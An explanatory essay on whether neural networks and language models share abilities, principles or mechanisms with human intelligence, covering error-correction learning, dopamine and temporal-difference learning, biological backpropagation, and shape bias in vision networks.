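# Do machine learning from examples and language models capture principles of human intelligence?

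## The claim and the background it needs

In May 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on modern AI, published the essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. Most of it concerns the dangers of very capable machines, but it starts from the premise that brains are biological machines and that researchers have found principles that can give rise to parts of human intelligence, such as "learning intuitive knowledge from examples and manipulating language skillfully". Bengio took this as a reason to think people can build machines as intelligent as themselves.

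The premise comes from a hypothesis Bengio had worked on for most of his career. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he describes it as the idea that intelligence rests on a few simple principles, as physics does. His evidence is that the recipe for learning stays short even when the resulting system has billions of adjustable numbers. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, contrast this with the view that intelligence is an enormous list of special tricks. If a few principles largely explain intelligence, a way of learning that succeeds at seeing should carry over to grammar with some adjustment, whereas on the rival view that success would tell us very little about grammar.

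### Three things the claim could mean

A principle that *can* produce a skill in a machine need not be the one that produces it in people. Later in the same essay, however, Bengio goes further and writes of working out the principles behind our own intelligence, about which he thinks science already has many clues. An example from Descartes helps keep the possibilities apart. He remarked in *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) that a craftsman could make two equally reliable clocks that looked the same from outside but worked quite differently inside.

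A wind-up clock and a digital quartz clock have a *shared ability* because both succeed at the same task, telling the time, whatever method they use. They also have a *shared principle*, the same general way of working with different parts, because each counts the beats of something that vibrates at a steady rate, a balance wheel in one and a crystal in the other. A sundial also tells the time, but it doesn't use this principle. The two clocks don't have a *shared mechanism*, which would require corresponding parts to carry out the same steps. The wind-up clock uses toothed wheels that turn in fixed ratios, while the digital clock uses a chip that adds to a stored number and resets it.

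The line between principle and mechanism depends on how finely one describes a system. The difference between two clocks' mechanisms disappears if both are described loosely enough. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr separated: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical material that runs the procedure. Here, "shared mechanism" refers to the procedure, so a chip could share a mechanism with a brain without containing neurons.

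Bengio concedes that evolution gave brains useful built-in tricks that current AI systems lack. His premise is stronger than the claim that brains and AI systems share abilities, but weaker than the claim that they share principles. How much of it holds may well differ from one skill to the next.

### How a network comes to know anything

A neural network is a program of many simple connected units. Each unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from other units, multiplies each by a connection strength, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

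output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

The connection strengths w are called *weights*, and they store what the network has learned. The function f makes the output nonlinear (one common choice turns every negative sum into zero). Without this nonlinearity, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers.

A training program, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. It runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with new examples, millions of times or more.

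A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words or fragments of words; Keller and Eisenmann mention a program that cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The right answer is the token that actually comes next in the text, so no one has to label anything, and engineers can train the model on a large part of the internet. This long first stage is called *pretraining*. Learning to predict the next word can teach a model facts, since a model that reliably completes "The capital of Peru is" must have Lima stored in its weights somehow.

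*Fine-tuning* is further training with a narrower aim. Developers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, or have people rate its answers and then adjust its weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Another kind of fine-tuning teaches the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers call models trained this way reasoning models, which appeared after Bengio's essay.

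An *inductive bias* is anything that makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others before it sees the data. For example, someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 and has to name the next. Doubling gives 16, while adding 2, then 4, then 6 gives 14. Both rules fit the data, so whatever makes the person choose one was there beforehand. Goyal and Bengio point to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learner generalises better than others on every possible problem, so a learner needs some bias to generalise at all. A good bias can greatly reduce the data a learner needs, and engineers often build one into a network's architecture. A convolutional network, for instance, scans every position in a picture with the same small detector, so it treats a pattern learned in one corner as the same pattern in another.

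Designers introduce other biases by accident. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) cites a 2020 experiment in which Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained several kinds of network on a small set of examples that fitted both a rule based on nested structure and a rule based on linear order. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, apparently learned the nested rule, while convolutional networks learned the linear one. So a network always has some bias, even when its designers build in no knowledge of the subject.

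### Skill without rules

Bengio's phrase "intuitive knowledge" refers to what people use quickly and without stating rules, as when they recognise a face or hear that a sentence is wrong. Goyal and Bengio give the example of everyday physics, where most people can handle moving objects well but could not explain the mechanism they rely on. Psychologists often call this fast mode of thinking System 1, and the slow, deliberate kind, such as doing long division or planning a route, System 2. Daniel Kahneman popularised these labels, which describe two ways of thinking rather than two parts of the brain.

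Bengio claimed much less about slow reasoning than about intuition. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and Yann LeCun thought the field had mostly worked out the principles of intuitive intelligence but was still missing parts of reasoning. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with them, believed the necessary ingredients were probably already known.

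For decades, intuition had seemed the harder part of intelligence to reproduce. Early AI researchers mostly wrote programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and in 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon claimed that such systems have everything general intelligence requires. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already attacked this idea in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that beginners follow rules, but skilled drivers and chess players just see what to do, and no one can write that skill down as a list of rules. Neural networks avoid this objection about rules because they can acquire a skill without anyone writing it down. But they don't answer Dreyfus's further claim that skill grows out of having a body and living among other people.

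The first major dispute over whether a network acquires a skill *as people do* was about English verbs. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network to turn verbs into their past tense, without giving it the rule "add -ed" or a list of exceptions. The network learned many verbs and seemed to show rule-like behaviour without containing a rule. During training its accuracy dipped and recovered, much as children's does when they discover the regular ending and start saying "feeled" for "felt".

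Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988. According to Kodner and colleagues, they showed that the dip appeared only because the network was trained on verbs in a severely unnatural order. They also found that the network overgeneralised patterns depending on how frequent they were, whereas children overgeneralise the regular ending whatever its frequency. Children also make far more errors in one direction than the other. Forms like "feeled" make up 5% to 10% of what they produce in studies of English, German and Spanish, while irregular forms of regular verbs ("wang" for "winged") make up 0.2% in English and 0.01% in Spanish. Kodner and colleagues report that much stronger networks, in studies up to 2023, got far more verbs right but still did not reproduce this asymmetry.

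They are linguists who side with Pinker and Prince, and they suggest that the fault lies in neural networks as a class. That goes further than their own logic allows, since they warn in the same article that one network's failure cannot condemn the whole class. The narrower result is still damaging, because these networks have the ability but their errors are evidence that they do not acquire it as children do.

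### Why a match is not enough

Much research on networks and brains runs on an argument of one shape. A model's answers or internal activity correlate with human behaviour or with recordings of human brains (call this P). Therefore the model does what people do (call this Q). Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, took statements of this kind from published papers and wrote the reasoning out:

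P → Q; P; therefore Q.

The argument's form is valid, but nothing supports its first step, P → Q. Researchers have reason to believe the reverse, Q → P, that if the model works as people do (Q), its behaviour should correlate with theirs (P). But Q doesn't follow from Q → P and P, and inferring it is a fallacy called affirming the consequent.

Guest and Martin also show that researchers do not believe P → Q themselves. If they did, they would have to accept that a model which fails to do what people do cannot correlate with people either. Engineers can alter a photograph of a panda in ways no person notices and get a network to label it a gibbon, a mistake people do not make. Yet hardly anyone concludes that the network's agreement with people on ordinary photographs was never there. Researchers count that agreement as evidence but take the failure to mean that the network needs different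 training or a better design.

One might complain that scientists never meant these arguments as deductions, only as a case for what is probable. Guest and Martin reply that the probabilistic version faces the same constraint. Bayes's rule makes it visible:

odds of the same works, given a match = prior odds × P(match | same works) ÷ P(match | different works)

Two clocks that agree on the time give a ratio of about one, since any decent clock would agree, and the match teaches nothing about the insides. The ratio can also be large. Descartes imagined a reader who shifts every letter of a coded Latin document by one place and finds that it makes good sense. Some other code might be the true one, but with a long document that is hardly credible. (He offered this in defence of his own physics, most of which turned out to be wrong.)

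A match between a model's behavior and people's is weak evidence of shared principles if a differently built system would probably have produced it too. This is often the case for language models, because they are trained to imitate human text and their output would resemble people's with almost any internal mechanism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes this argument about Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, and uses the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring human-like inner workings from human-level performance.

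Despite this caution, networks can still teach us something about minds. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, use chess to explain why. People can play it with carved pieces or with coconuts on sand, so no physical property makes something a pawn. Still, an observer who did not know the rules and noticed that all the pieces in the front row had the same shape would have a good clue that they move alike. Researchers who study the mind are in a similar position, and the internal structure of one system can suggest what to look for in another, even where the two might differ.

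### What each kind of evidence can support

Five kinds of evidence come up again and again in this field, and they do not bear on the same reading of the claim.

| Evidence | What researchers check | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Whether machine and people solve the same problems | Shared ability |
| Patterns of error | Whether both go wrong in the same places and in the same way | Shared principle; a clear mismatch counts against shared mechanism |
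| Prediction of behaviour or brain activity | How well a model forecasts people's choices or recordings of their brains | Shared principle, weakly |
| Intervention on internal parts | What changes in the output when someone alters a part | The mechanism in the machine; shared mechanism only alongside similar evidence from people |
| Course of learning | The order in which skills appear, and how much data they take | A shared principle of learning |

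Even success on a task needs careful interpretation, because networks are very good at finding shortcuts. Kodner and colleagues describe models that answered four-option questions about pictures. The models got 65.7% right when given the picture and the question. When given only the four answers, they still got 52.9% right, compared with 25% for guessing. They could therefore get most of their score without seeing the picture.

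Kodner and colleagues hold that a network's failures inform science more than its successes, because there are many ways to reach a right answer and fewer reasons for two systems to share a peculiar mistake. Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman instead regard a success as proof that some network can do the task and a failure as ambiguous. Both positions seem right, but about different claims. A single sound success settles whether the ability is possible for a network, but failures matter more for a claim about how people do the task.

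A *probe* is a simple classifier that tries to read some piece of information off a network's activity. Keller and Eisenmann report one that told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using one middle layer of a small language model. A probe like this shows that the information is present, but to learn whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activity and see if the answers change. Even a complete account of the network wouldn't show whether human intelligence works the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) advises researchers to treat mechanisms found inside a model as hypotheses about the outside world and test them there.

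## Learning by correcting errors

The rule that adjusts a network's weights is short enough to work through by hand. Take a single unit with one weight of 0.5 and an input of 2, and leave out the function f. The output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the right answer is 3, the error is 3 − 1 = 2. The weight then changes by this amount:

change in weight = learning rate × error × input

The learning rate is a small number that engineers choose to keep the steps short. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4, to 0.9, and the same input now produces an output of 1.8. The error drops from 2 to 1.2, and another step on the same example would bring it to 0.72.

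The formula includes the input because the input determines how much the weight affects the output. If the input is 0, the weight did not contribute to the error and stays the same. The formula comes from using half the squared error as the *loss*, the quantity to reduce, and moving the weight down the slope of the loss. Engineers call this *gradient descent*.

### The same rule in animals

Psychologists arrived at nearly the same formula by studying animals. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how an animal comes to expect an outcome, such as food, from a cue, such as a bell:

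ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between one cue and the outcome, and ΔV is its change on one trial. λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. The part in brackets is the error, which is the outcome minus what the animal expected. α and β depend on how noticeable the cue and the outcome are, and together they act as the learning rate. A cue counts as an input of 1 if present and 0 if absent. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) quotes Rescorla's 1988 remark that the rule for networks is "virtually identical" to this one.

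Because of the sum in the brackets, what an animal learns about one cue depends on what the other cues present already predict. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats to fear a noise by following it with a shock. He then presented the noise together with a light before the shock, and the rats learned very little about the light. An animal that merely counted pairings would have learned to fear the light. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the noise already predicts the shock, so ΣV equals λ, the error is zero and the rats learn nothing about the light.

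The rule also makes some wrong predictions. It predicts that when food stops following the bell, V will fall to zero and stay there, but a response that has died out often returns after a rest.

### Dopamine and surprise

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a whole trial as one moment and so leaves out timing. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed for machines in the 1980s, corrects a prediction at every moment by comparing it with the next one:

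error = reward now + value of the next moment − value of this moment

"Value" here means all the reward the learner expects from that point on. Suppose a light always comes before a drop of juice worth 1. Before learning, the juice is unexpected, so the error is 1 when it arrives. After learning, the error of 1 occurs at the light instead, because the light unexpectedly raises the value from 0 to 1. When the juice arrives, the error is now 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

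Wolfram Schultz had recorded this pattern from single neurons in monkeys' midbrains. The neurons release dopamine, a chemical that affects how connections between other neurons change. They fired in a burst when a monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned the cue, they fired at the cue and no longer at the juice, and when the expected juice failed to arrive, their firing dipped below its resting rate. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described how this firing matched the error in temporal-difference learning. Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested another version of the model in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (2009). They split the learner into many small agents that each valued delayed rewards differently, and the error still matched the dopamine recordings. The match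 therefore supports the general idea more than any one version of it.

A more telling match came later, from work on AI. Programs that learn by reward perform better if they learn the whole range of possible rewards and not just the average. One way to do this is to have different units weight good and bad surprises differently. Suppose the reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance. A unit that weights good and bad surprises equally settles on a prediction of 5. A unit that gives good surprises four times the weight settles on 8, where a good surprise of 2, multiplied by 4, balances a bad surprise of 8. A unit that gives bad surprises four times the weight settles on 2. Together, the units hold information about the spread of rewards that an average would lose.

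In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues looked for this in dopamine neurons recorded from mice. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* describes their finding that the neurons differed in the size of reward at which their response switched from negative to positive, and in how heavily they weighted good and bad surprises. The two differences were correlated across neurons, as the theory requires. Researchers could reconstruct the range of rewards from the neurons' responses. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in single neurons in the primate cortex, the brain's outer layer.

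This is much better evidence than a general resemblance, because a learner that worked differently would have no particular reason to show that link between the two differences. Researchers don't yet know how the brain computes the error. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* describes two possibilities. The brain may calculate a single error from a combined value, or it may calculate separate errors in two pathways, one that learns mainly from good surprises and one that learns mainly from bad ones.

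### Who is to blame for a mistake?

Dopamine spreads to large groups of neurons at once, but a network with several layers needs corrections that differ from unit to unit. Adding two units, A and B, between the input and the output of the earlier example shows why. The input is still 2 and each unit has an incoming weight of 0.5, so A and B both produce 1. A connects to the output with a weight of 1.5 and B with a weight of −0.5, so the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The target is 3, so the error is again 2. Working out how to change the incoming weights of A and B, which have no targets of their own, is called the *credit-assignment problem*.

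Raising A raises the output, while raising B lowers it. *Backpropagation* calculates each unit's share of the error by multiplying the error by the weight that leads from that unit to the output. A's share is 2 × 1.5 = 3 and B's is 2 × (−0.5) = −1. The usual rule then adjusts the incoming weights, using these shares as the errors. At a learning rate of 0.05, A's weight rises by 0.05 × 3 × 2 = 0.3, to 0.8, and B's falls by 0.1, to 0.4. The two outgoing weights each rise by 0.05 × 2 × 1 = 0.1, to 1.6 and −0.4. A now produces 1.6 and B produces 0.8, so the output is 2.56 − 0.32 = 2.24.

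In a deeper network, the training program repeats the multiplication layer by layer from the output back to the input, including the slope of f at each unit. One backward sweep gives the correction for every weight, even if there are billions. If A and B had both received the raw error of 2, both would have risen, and the rise in B would have undone part of the improvement from A. A network can learn from one shared signal by trying random changes and keeping those that help, but this becomes very slow as the number of units grows.

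### Why a brain seems unable to do this

The program used −0.5, the strength of the connection from B to the output, to work out B's share. A computer can look this number up. But a synapse, the junction between two neurons, passes signals mainly one way, so a brain would need a second set of connections running backwards with the same strengths. It would also have to keep the two sets matched as learning changed them. Backpropagation also requires activity to run forward through the network and then stay fixed while the errors travel back. New input keeps arriving in the brain, so neurons don't pause like this.

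Learning depends less on exact copies of the forward weights than people had thought. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors back through fixed random weights, and their networks still learned. The forward weights gradually shifted until the random feedback pushed them in roughly the right direction, which is why the method is called *feedback alignment*. But in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that it did much worse than backpropagation on a large collection of photographs.

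*Backpropagation and the Brain*, a 2020 review by Lillicrap, Hinton and three colleagues, proposed that the brain may not need to send errors as such. Feedback connections, which are found throughout the cortex, could nudge neurons towards better activity, and each neuron could treat the resulting change in its activity as its error. Yuan (2020), in *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation*, quotes the review's argument that evolution would favour "getting as close as possible to computing the gradients" that efficient learning needs. This is a good reason to look for such a method in the brain, but it isn't evidence that the brain has one, because evolution doesn't produce everything that would be useful to animals, such as radio.

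*‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer model in which one population of neurons carries predictions and another carries errors. Both are always active, so the model needs no separate phases, and it approximates backpropagation across many brain areas. Recordings from people, monkeys, mice and birds support the model, because they show responses to mismatches between expected and actual stimuli. Still, a simulation can only show that the cortex could work this way.

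A brain would also have to grow such a circuit itself, whereas engineers design the machinery that trains an artificial network. *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026) describes a network from MIT whose units began with random connections and only simple instructions about when those connections should change. The units organised themselves into a network that learns. Qianli Liao, who worked on it, thinks neuroscientists should judge a model by how far it can organise itself in this way rather than by how well it performs.

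### Changing activity before weights

The brain may learn by something other than backpropagation. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that neurons first settle into the activity that would have given the right answer, and the connections then change to make that activity permanent. They call this *prospective configuration*. Backpropagation works in the opposite order, changing the connection weights first, which then changes the activity.

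In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing because its ear is injured. Suppose a network connects the sight of the river to both expectations through one shared middle unit, with every weight set to 1 and a learning rate of 0.2. One step of backpropagation lowers the expected sound from 1 to 0.64, but it also weakens the connection from the river to the shared unit, so the expected smell falls from 1 to 0.8 even though the bear was right about the salmon.

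Under prospective configuration, the middle unit first settles at about 0.67, a compromise between what the bear saw, heard and smelled. At that level the unit would predict too little smell, so the connection to smell grows stronger and offsets most of the damage. The predicted sound falls to 0.85, and the predicted smell only to 0.97. The step is smaller, but for each unit of improvement in the sound prediction, it does less than a third as much damage to the smell prediction. In simulations by Song and colleagues, this kind of network also learned faster from single examples and forgot less of an old task while learning a new one.

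Some human data also fit prospective configuration. In one experiment, people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it one way when the background was blue and the opposite way when it was red. Later they felt the "blue" push once against a red background, and this changed how they moved on the next blue trial. Backpropagation could not reproduce this in a small network because the unit representing the blue background was inactive, so its input to the next layer was zero and its weights could not change. Under prospective configuration, the push partly activated that unit. In another experiment, people chose between two options, one of which was always better. When a choice went unrewarded, a brain signal for expected reward rose for the option they had not chosen.

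These results count against backpropagation in small networks that the researchers designed for each task, although larger networks gave the same result for the stick experiment. They are weaker evidence that brains use prospective configuration. Earlier researchers had explained the same behaviour with models in which people use probability to infer the hidden situation, but those models don't specify how the connections change afterwards. Prospective configuration is also similar enough to backpropagation that, as Song and colleagues note, changing the weights after only the first few steps of settling makes the two equivalent.

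### Teaching signals for single neurons

*Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge* points out that learning rules can all reduce error yet produce quite different patterns of activity during learning. Recordings from real brains could therefore help to choose between the rules, but scientists usually don't know whether a given neuron should fire more or less for an animal to do better at a task.

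Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, got around this with a task in which they set each neuron's role. They picked two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex and had a computer rotate a striped pattern on a screen according to the difference in activity between the groups. When the pattern reached a target angle, the mouse got a reward. One group therefore acted as unit A in the example above and the other as unit B. All six mice learned the task.

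The team monitored both the cell bodies and the dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals. Feedback from other brain areas arrives mostly at the far ends of the dendrites, which would keep it apart from ordinary input without separate phases. When the error was shrinking, the dendrites of the first group were more active than expected from their cell bodies, and those of the second group were less active. When the error was growing, the pattern reversed. A single signal sent to every neuron would have affected both groups the same way. In other mice, the researchers used light to switch on cells that inhibit these dendrites, which removed the opposing signals and disrupted learning. The work appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Mark Harnett, who led it, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that it was the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the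 cortex.

The result is striking, but it isn't backpropagation. The signals followed the *change* in the error, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself. The link from neurons to pattern also existed only in the experimenters' computer, so the mouse's brain had no forward connections to trace back and must have estimated each group's effect from experience. The individual signals were faint. A program using the dendrites' activity correctly predicted a trial's success or failure 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Francioni and colleagues say they do not know where the signals come from, or how far the signals change connections rather than help with the task at that moment.

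### The new associationism

The philosopher Rothschild draws on deep learning to defend a modest form of *associationism*, the old view that minds learn by gradually adjusting associations in response to experience. His claim is about the general form of learning, so it doesn't depend on brains containing anything like backpropagation or the networks behind today's AI.

He argues from the range of things that *supervised learning* can now do. In this method, a system adjusts itself to match known correct answers. Sutton has objected that this doesn't happen in nature, where squirrels learn about the world without going to school. But engineers have found ways to get the correct answers without a teacher. For a language model, they come from the text itself. To train an image generator, engineers add random noise to a picture and have the network predict the noise. The result of a chess game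 is known only at the end, so temporal-difference learning has a chess program predict how promising each position is and uses the program's later estimates as the correct answers. Rothschild suggests that brains may do something similar, since each moment of experience can correct the prediction made just before it, and dopamine seems to signal a temporal-difference error.

If he is right, this supports Bengio's hypothesis that a few principles lie behind intelligence. It also weakens an old argument, which the philosopher Peter Carruthers still made in 2002, that there were "principled reasons" why networks of this kind could not explain structured thinking. Networks trained by gradual error correction now do a great deal that looks like structured thinking, even if what they do once trained no longer resembles conditioning.

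All of this shows what the method can do in machines, but not whether people learn by it. Rothschild's conclusions hold only if AI systems are useful models of human learning, and he grants that they need far more data than people and fail in different ways. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, more bluntly describes current models as "not biologically, cognitively, or developmentally plausible".

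The claim that people and machines both learn from errors may also be too vague to tell us much. A student who tries out a theory, sees it fail and drops it has learned from an error without gradually adjusting anything. Almost any learner that improves must respond to its failures somehow, so finding that people and machines both do so is very weak evidence that they work alike. Rothschild concedes that nearly any learning problem can be recast to include some kind of feedback, and bases his argument on how many problems machines can actually solve this way.

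This objection applies less to more specific claims. The Rescorla-Wagner rule would be wrong if animals only counted pairings, but Kamin's rats behaved as it predicts. The theory of optimistic and pessimistic neurons was at even greater risk of being wrong, because it came from AI and predicted a detail of dopamine cells that could easily have been absent. So there is a good case for a shared principle in learning about rewards. The case for neuron-specific corrections in the cortex is promising but new, and its most direct evidence comes from mice. No one has direct evidence that any brain runs backpropagation itself.

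Error correction is harder to call a principle of *human* intelligence, because rats, mice and monkeys seem to have it too and none of them learns to talk. People may well need it for everything they learn, but something else must explain why they learn so much that other animals don't. Rothschild's account allows for this, because one learning rule can work with very different built-in structures, and he accepts that infants may start with biases specific to number, space and other people's actions. The machines depend on built-in structure too. In his view, networks could feasibly learn to recognise objects only once engineers gave them the convolutional design, modelled on the mammalian brain.

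## Learning to recognise objects

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers recording the brightness and colour of each point. A network that recognises objects has to turn those numbers into a word such as "cat", even though a small movement of the camera changes almost all of them. By the early 2010s, convolutional networks recognised objects well enough that neuroscientists began to ask whether the brain does it the same way.

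### From pixels to a label

A convolutional network starts with small detectors. One might cover a square of three by three pixels, with weights of −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. If the left column is black (0) and the right column is white (1), the weighted sum is 3. On a plain white patch, the positive and negative weights cancel and the sum is 0. The detector therefore responds to vertical edges that are dark on the left. The network applies it at every position to produce a map of where such edges are, and does the same with many other detectors.

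The next layer takes these maps as input instead of the pixels. For instance, a detector that adds the signals for a vertical edge and a horizontal edge at the same point responds to a corner. Every few layers the network shrinks its maps, so a unit in a later layer covers more of the picture. The last layer gives each category a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Backpropagation sets the detectors' weights, so no one designs the detectors.

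Part of this design came from neuroscience. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the visual cortex of cats that responded to an edge at one angle in one place, and others that responded to the same edge across a wider area. In monkeys and people, the signals used for recognising objects pass through areas V1, V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where neurons respond to complicated things such as faces, largely wherever they appear. Engineers copied this general layout, so the layout is not evidence that networks and brains arrived at the same solution, but they did not copy what the later layers should respond to.

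### Predicting the neurons of monkeys

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared those later layers with recordings from monkeys' IT. They trained networks only to classify pictures, then used a simple statistical fit to predict each neuron's response to a picture from the network's activity. The predictions were far better than those of earlier models. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) add in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that a network trained to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly on the neural recordings. This suggested that the same principle, the need to recognise objects, had shaped both the network and IT.

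Later work found the same order of stages in networks and the visual system. According to *STSBench*, a dataset of recordings from another part of the monkey visual system, early layers best predict V1, and later layers best predict V4 and IT. But a network can predict the brain well without this order. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on human brain scans. When each visual area had its own branch of the network, the branches did not form a hierarchy but still made accurate predictions.

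Early results also led people to expect that better classifiers would be better models of the brain, and for some years they were. But Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys and found that the more accurate ones predicted IT less well. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. A small network that got 74.3% of ImageNet right predicted the neurons' responses as well as a much larger one that got 84.9%. In the 2025 article, Linsley, Feng and Serre put the turning point at about 70% accuracy. The best networks at that level explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate ones explained less.

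The 2023 recordings came from only 95 neurons, in regions chosen because they respond to faces, and each monkey saw just 14 pictures. That alone would be weak evidence, but the same decline appears in three other sets of recordings. The monkeys saw each picture in many positions, so the researchers could map which parts of it drove the neurons, and these maps help to explain the decline. The neurons responded strongly to faces, objects and things that usually go with faces, while the best-fitting units of highly accurate networks responded to the background. A network can raise its score on ImageNet by learning cues that are useless to a monkey, such as the water that tends to appear with fish, or even the watermark on certain photographs.

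Linsley and colleagues corrected most of this. People had marked the parts of 200,000 photographs that they found important for recognising the object. The researchers penalised networks during training for relying on other parts, and the resulting networks predicted activity in IT better than any others they tested. The training seems to have been a bigger problem than the large differences in design between the cortex and the networks.

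People judge similarity at several levels. They see two breeds of dog as more alike than a dog and a bird, and a dog and a bird as more alike than a dog and a chair. Networks tend to capture some of these levels and miss others. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a "teacher" network to imitate people's similarity judgements, then used it to fine-tune existing image networks. The fine-tuned networks agreed better with people at all levels and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of picture.

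When training includes people's answers, it's no surprise that networks agree more closely with people, and this doesn't show that human vision develops in the same way. It is more interesting that the first group of networks also improved on comparisons with neurons, and the second at handling unfamiliar pictures, although neither was trained to do so.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Many researchers had assumed that the layers of a network assemble edges into parts, and parts into whole shapes, much as people recognise an object mainly by its shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures in which shape and texture disagree. A program combined, for example, the outline of a cat with the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then picked one of 16 categories. The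 researchers scored the answers like this:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that many studies use as a standard, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other networks. Given an ordinary photograph of a cat, ResNet-50 gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71.1%. When the cat had elephant skin, it gave "Indian elephant" 63.9%, and the next most probable labels were a lemur and a black swan.

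A network can recognise the objects in many ImageNet photographs without learning whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches nine pixels wide, too small to contain any object's outline. Its top five guesses still included the right answer for 70% of the photographs. They also repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated what the object was. The same ResNet-50 design, trained on the repainted photographs, had a shape bias of 81%. So the design can learn to use shape, and the low score came from the training data.

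Scores rose further over the next few years, partly because models grew larger and partly because some were combined with language models. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes one of the larger models, ViT-22B, a transformer that cuts a picture into patches and combines information from each patch with information from all the others. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested vision-language models, which join an image network to a language model and can answer questions about pictures. These relied on shape more than ResNet-50 did but much less than people do. Changing only the wording of the instructions moved one model's score between 49% and 72%. Such a model must hold information about both shape and texture, and its score reflects which of them it uses.

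Image generators scored highest for bias towards shape. Researchers can use a generator as a classifier by checking which label best helps it to reconstruct a picture. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), three generators used this way were about as biased towards shape as people are, and one scored above the human average.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) bears more directly on how people learn. Newborns see a blurred, pale world with little contrast, and their sight takes years to mature. The researchers collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and altered the training pictures to match, starting with the newborn's view and gradually sharpening it. This raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to 90% on 1.5 million photographs. The version with the highest shape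 bias lost some accuracy, while a milder version reached a shape bias of 70% and became slightly more accurate.

| Who or what classified the pictures | Shape bias | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 96% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | 22% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs | 81% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| Vision-language models of 2024 | 53–74% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
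| ViT-22B | 87% | *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* |
| Three image generators | 92–99% | *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* |
| ResNet-50, simulated visual development | 90–94% | Lu and colleagues |

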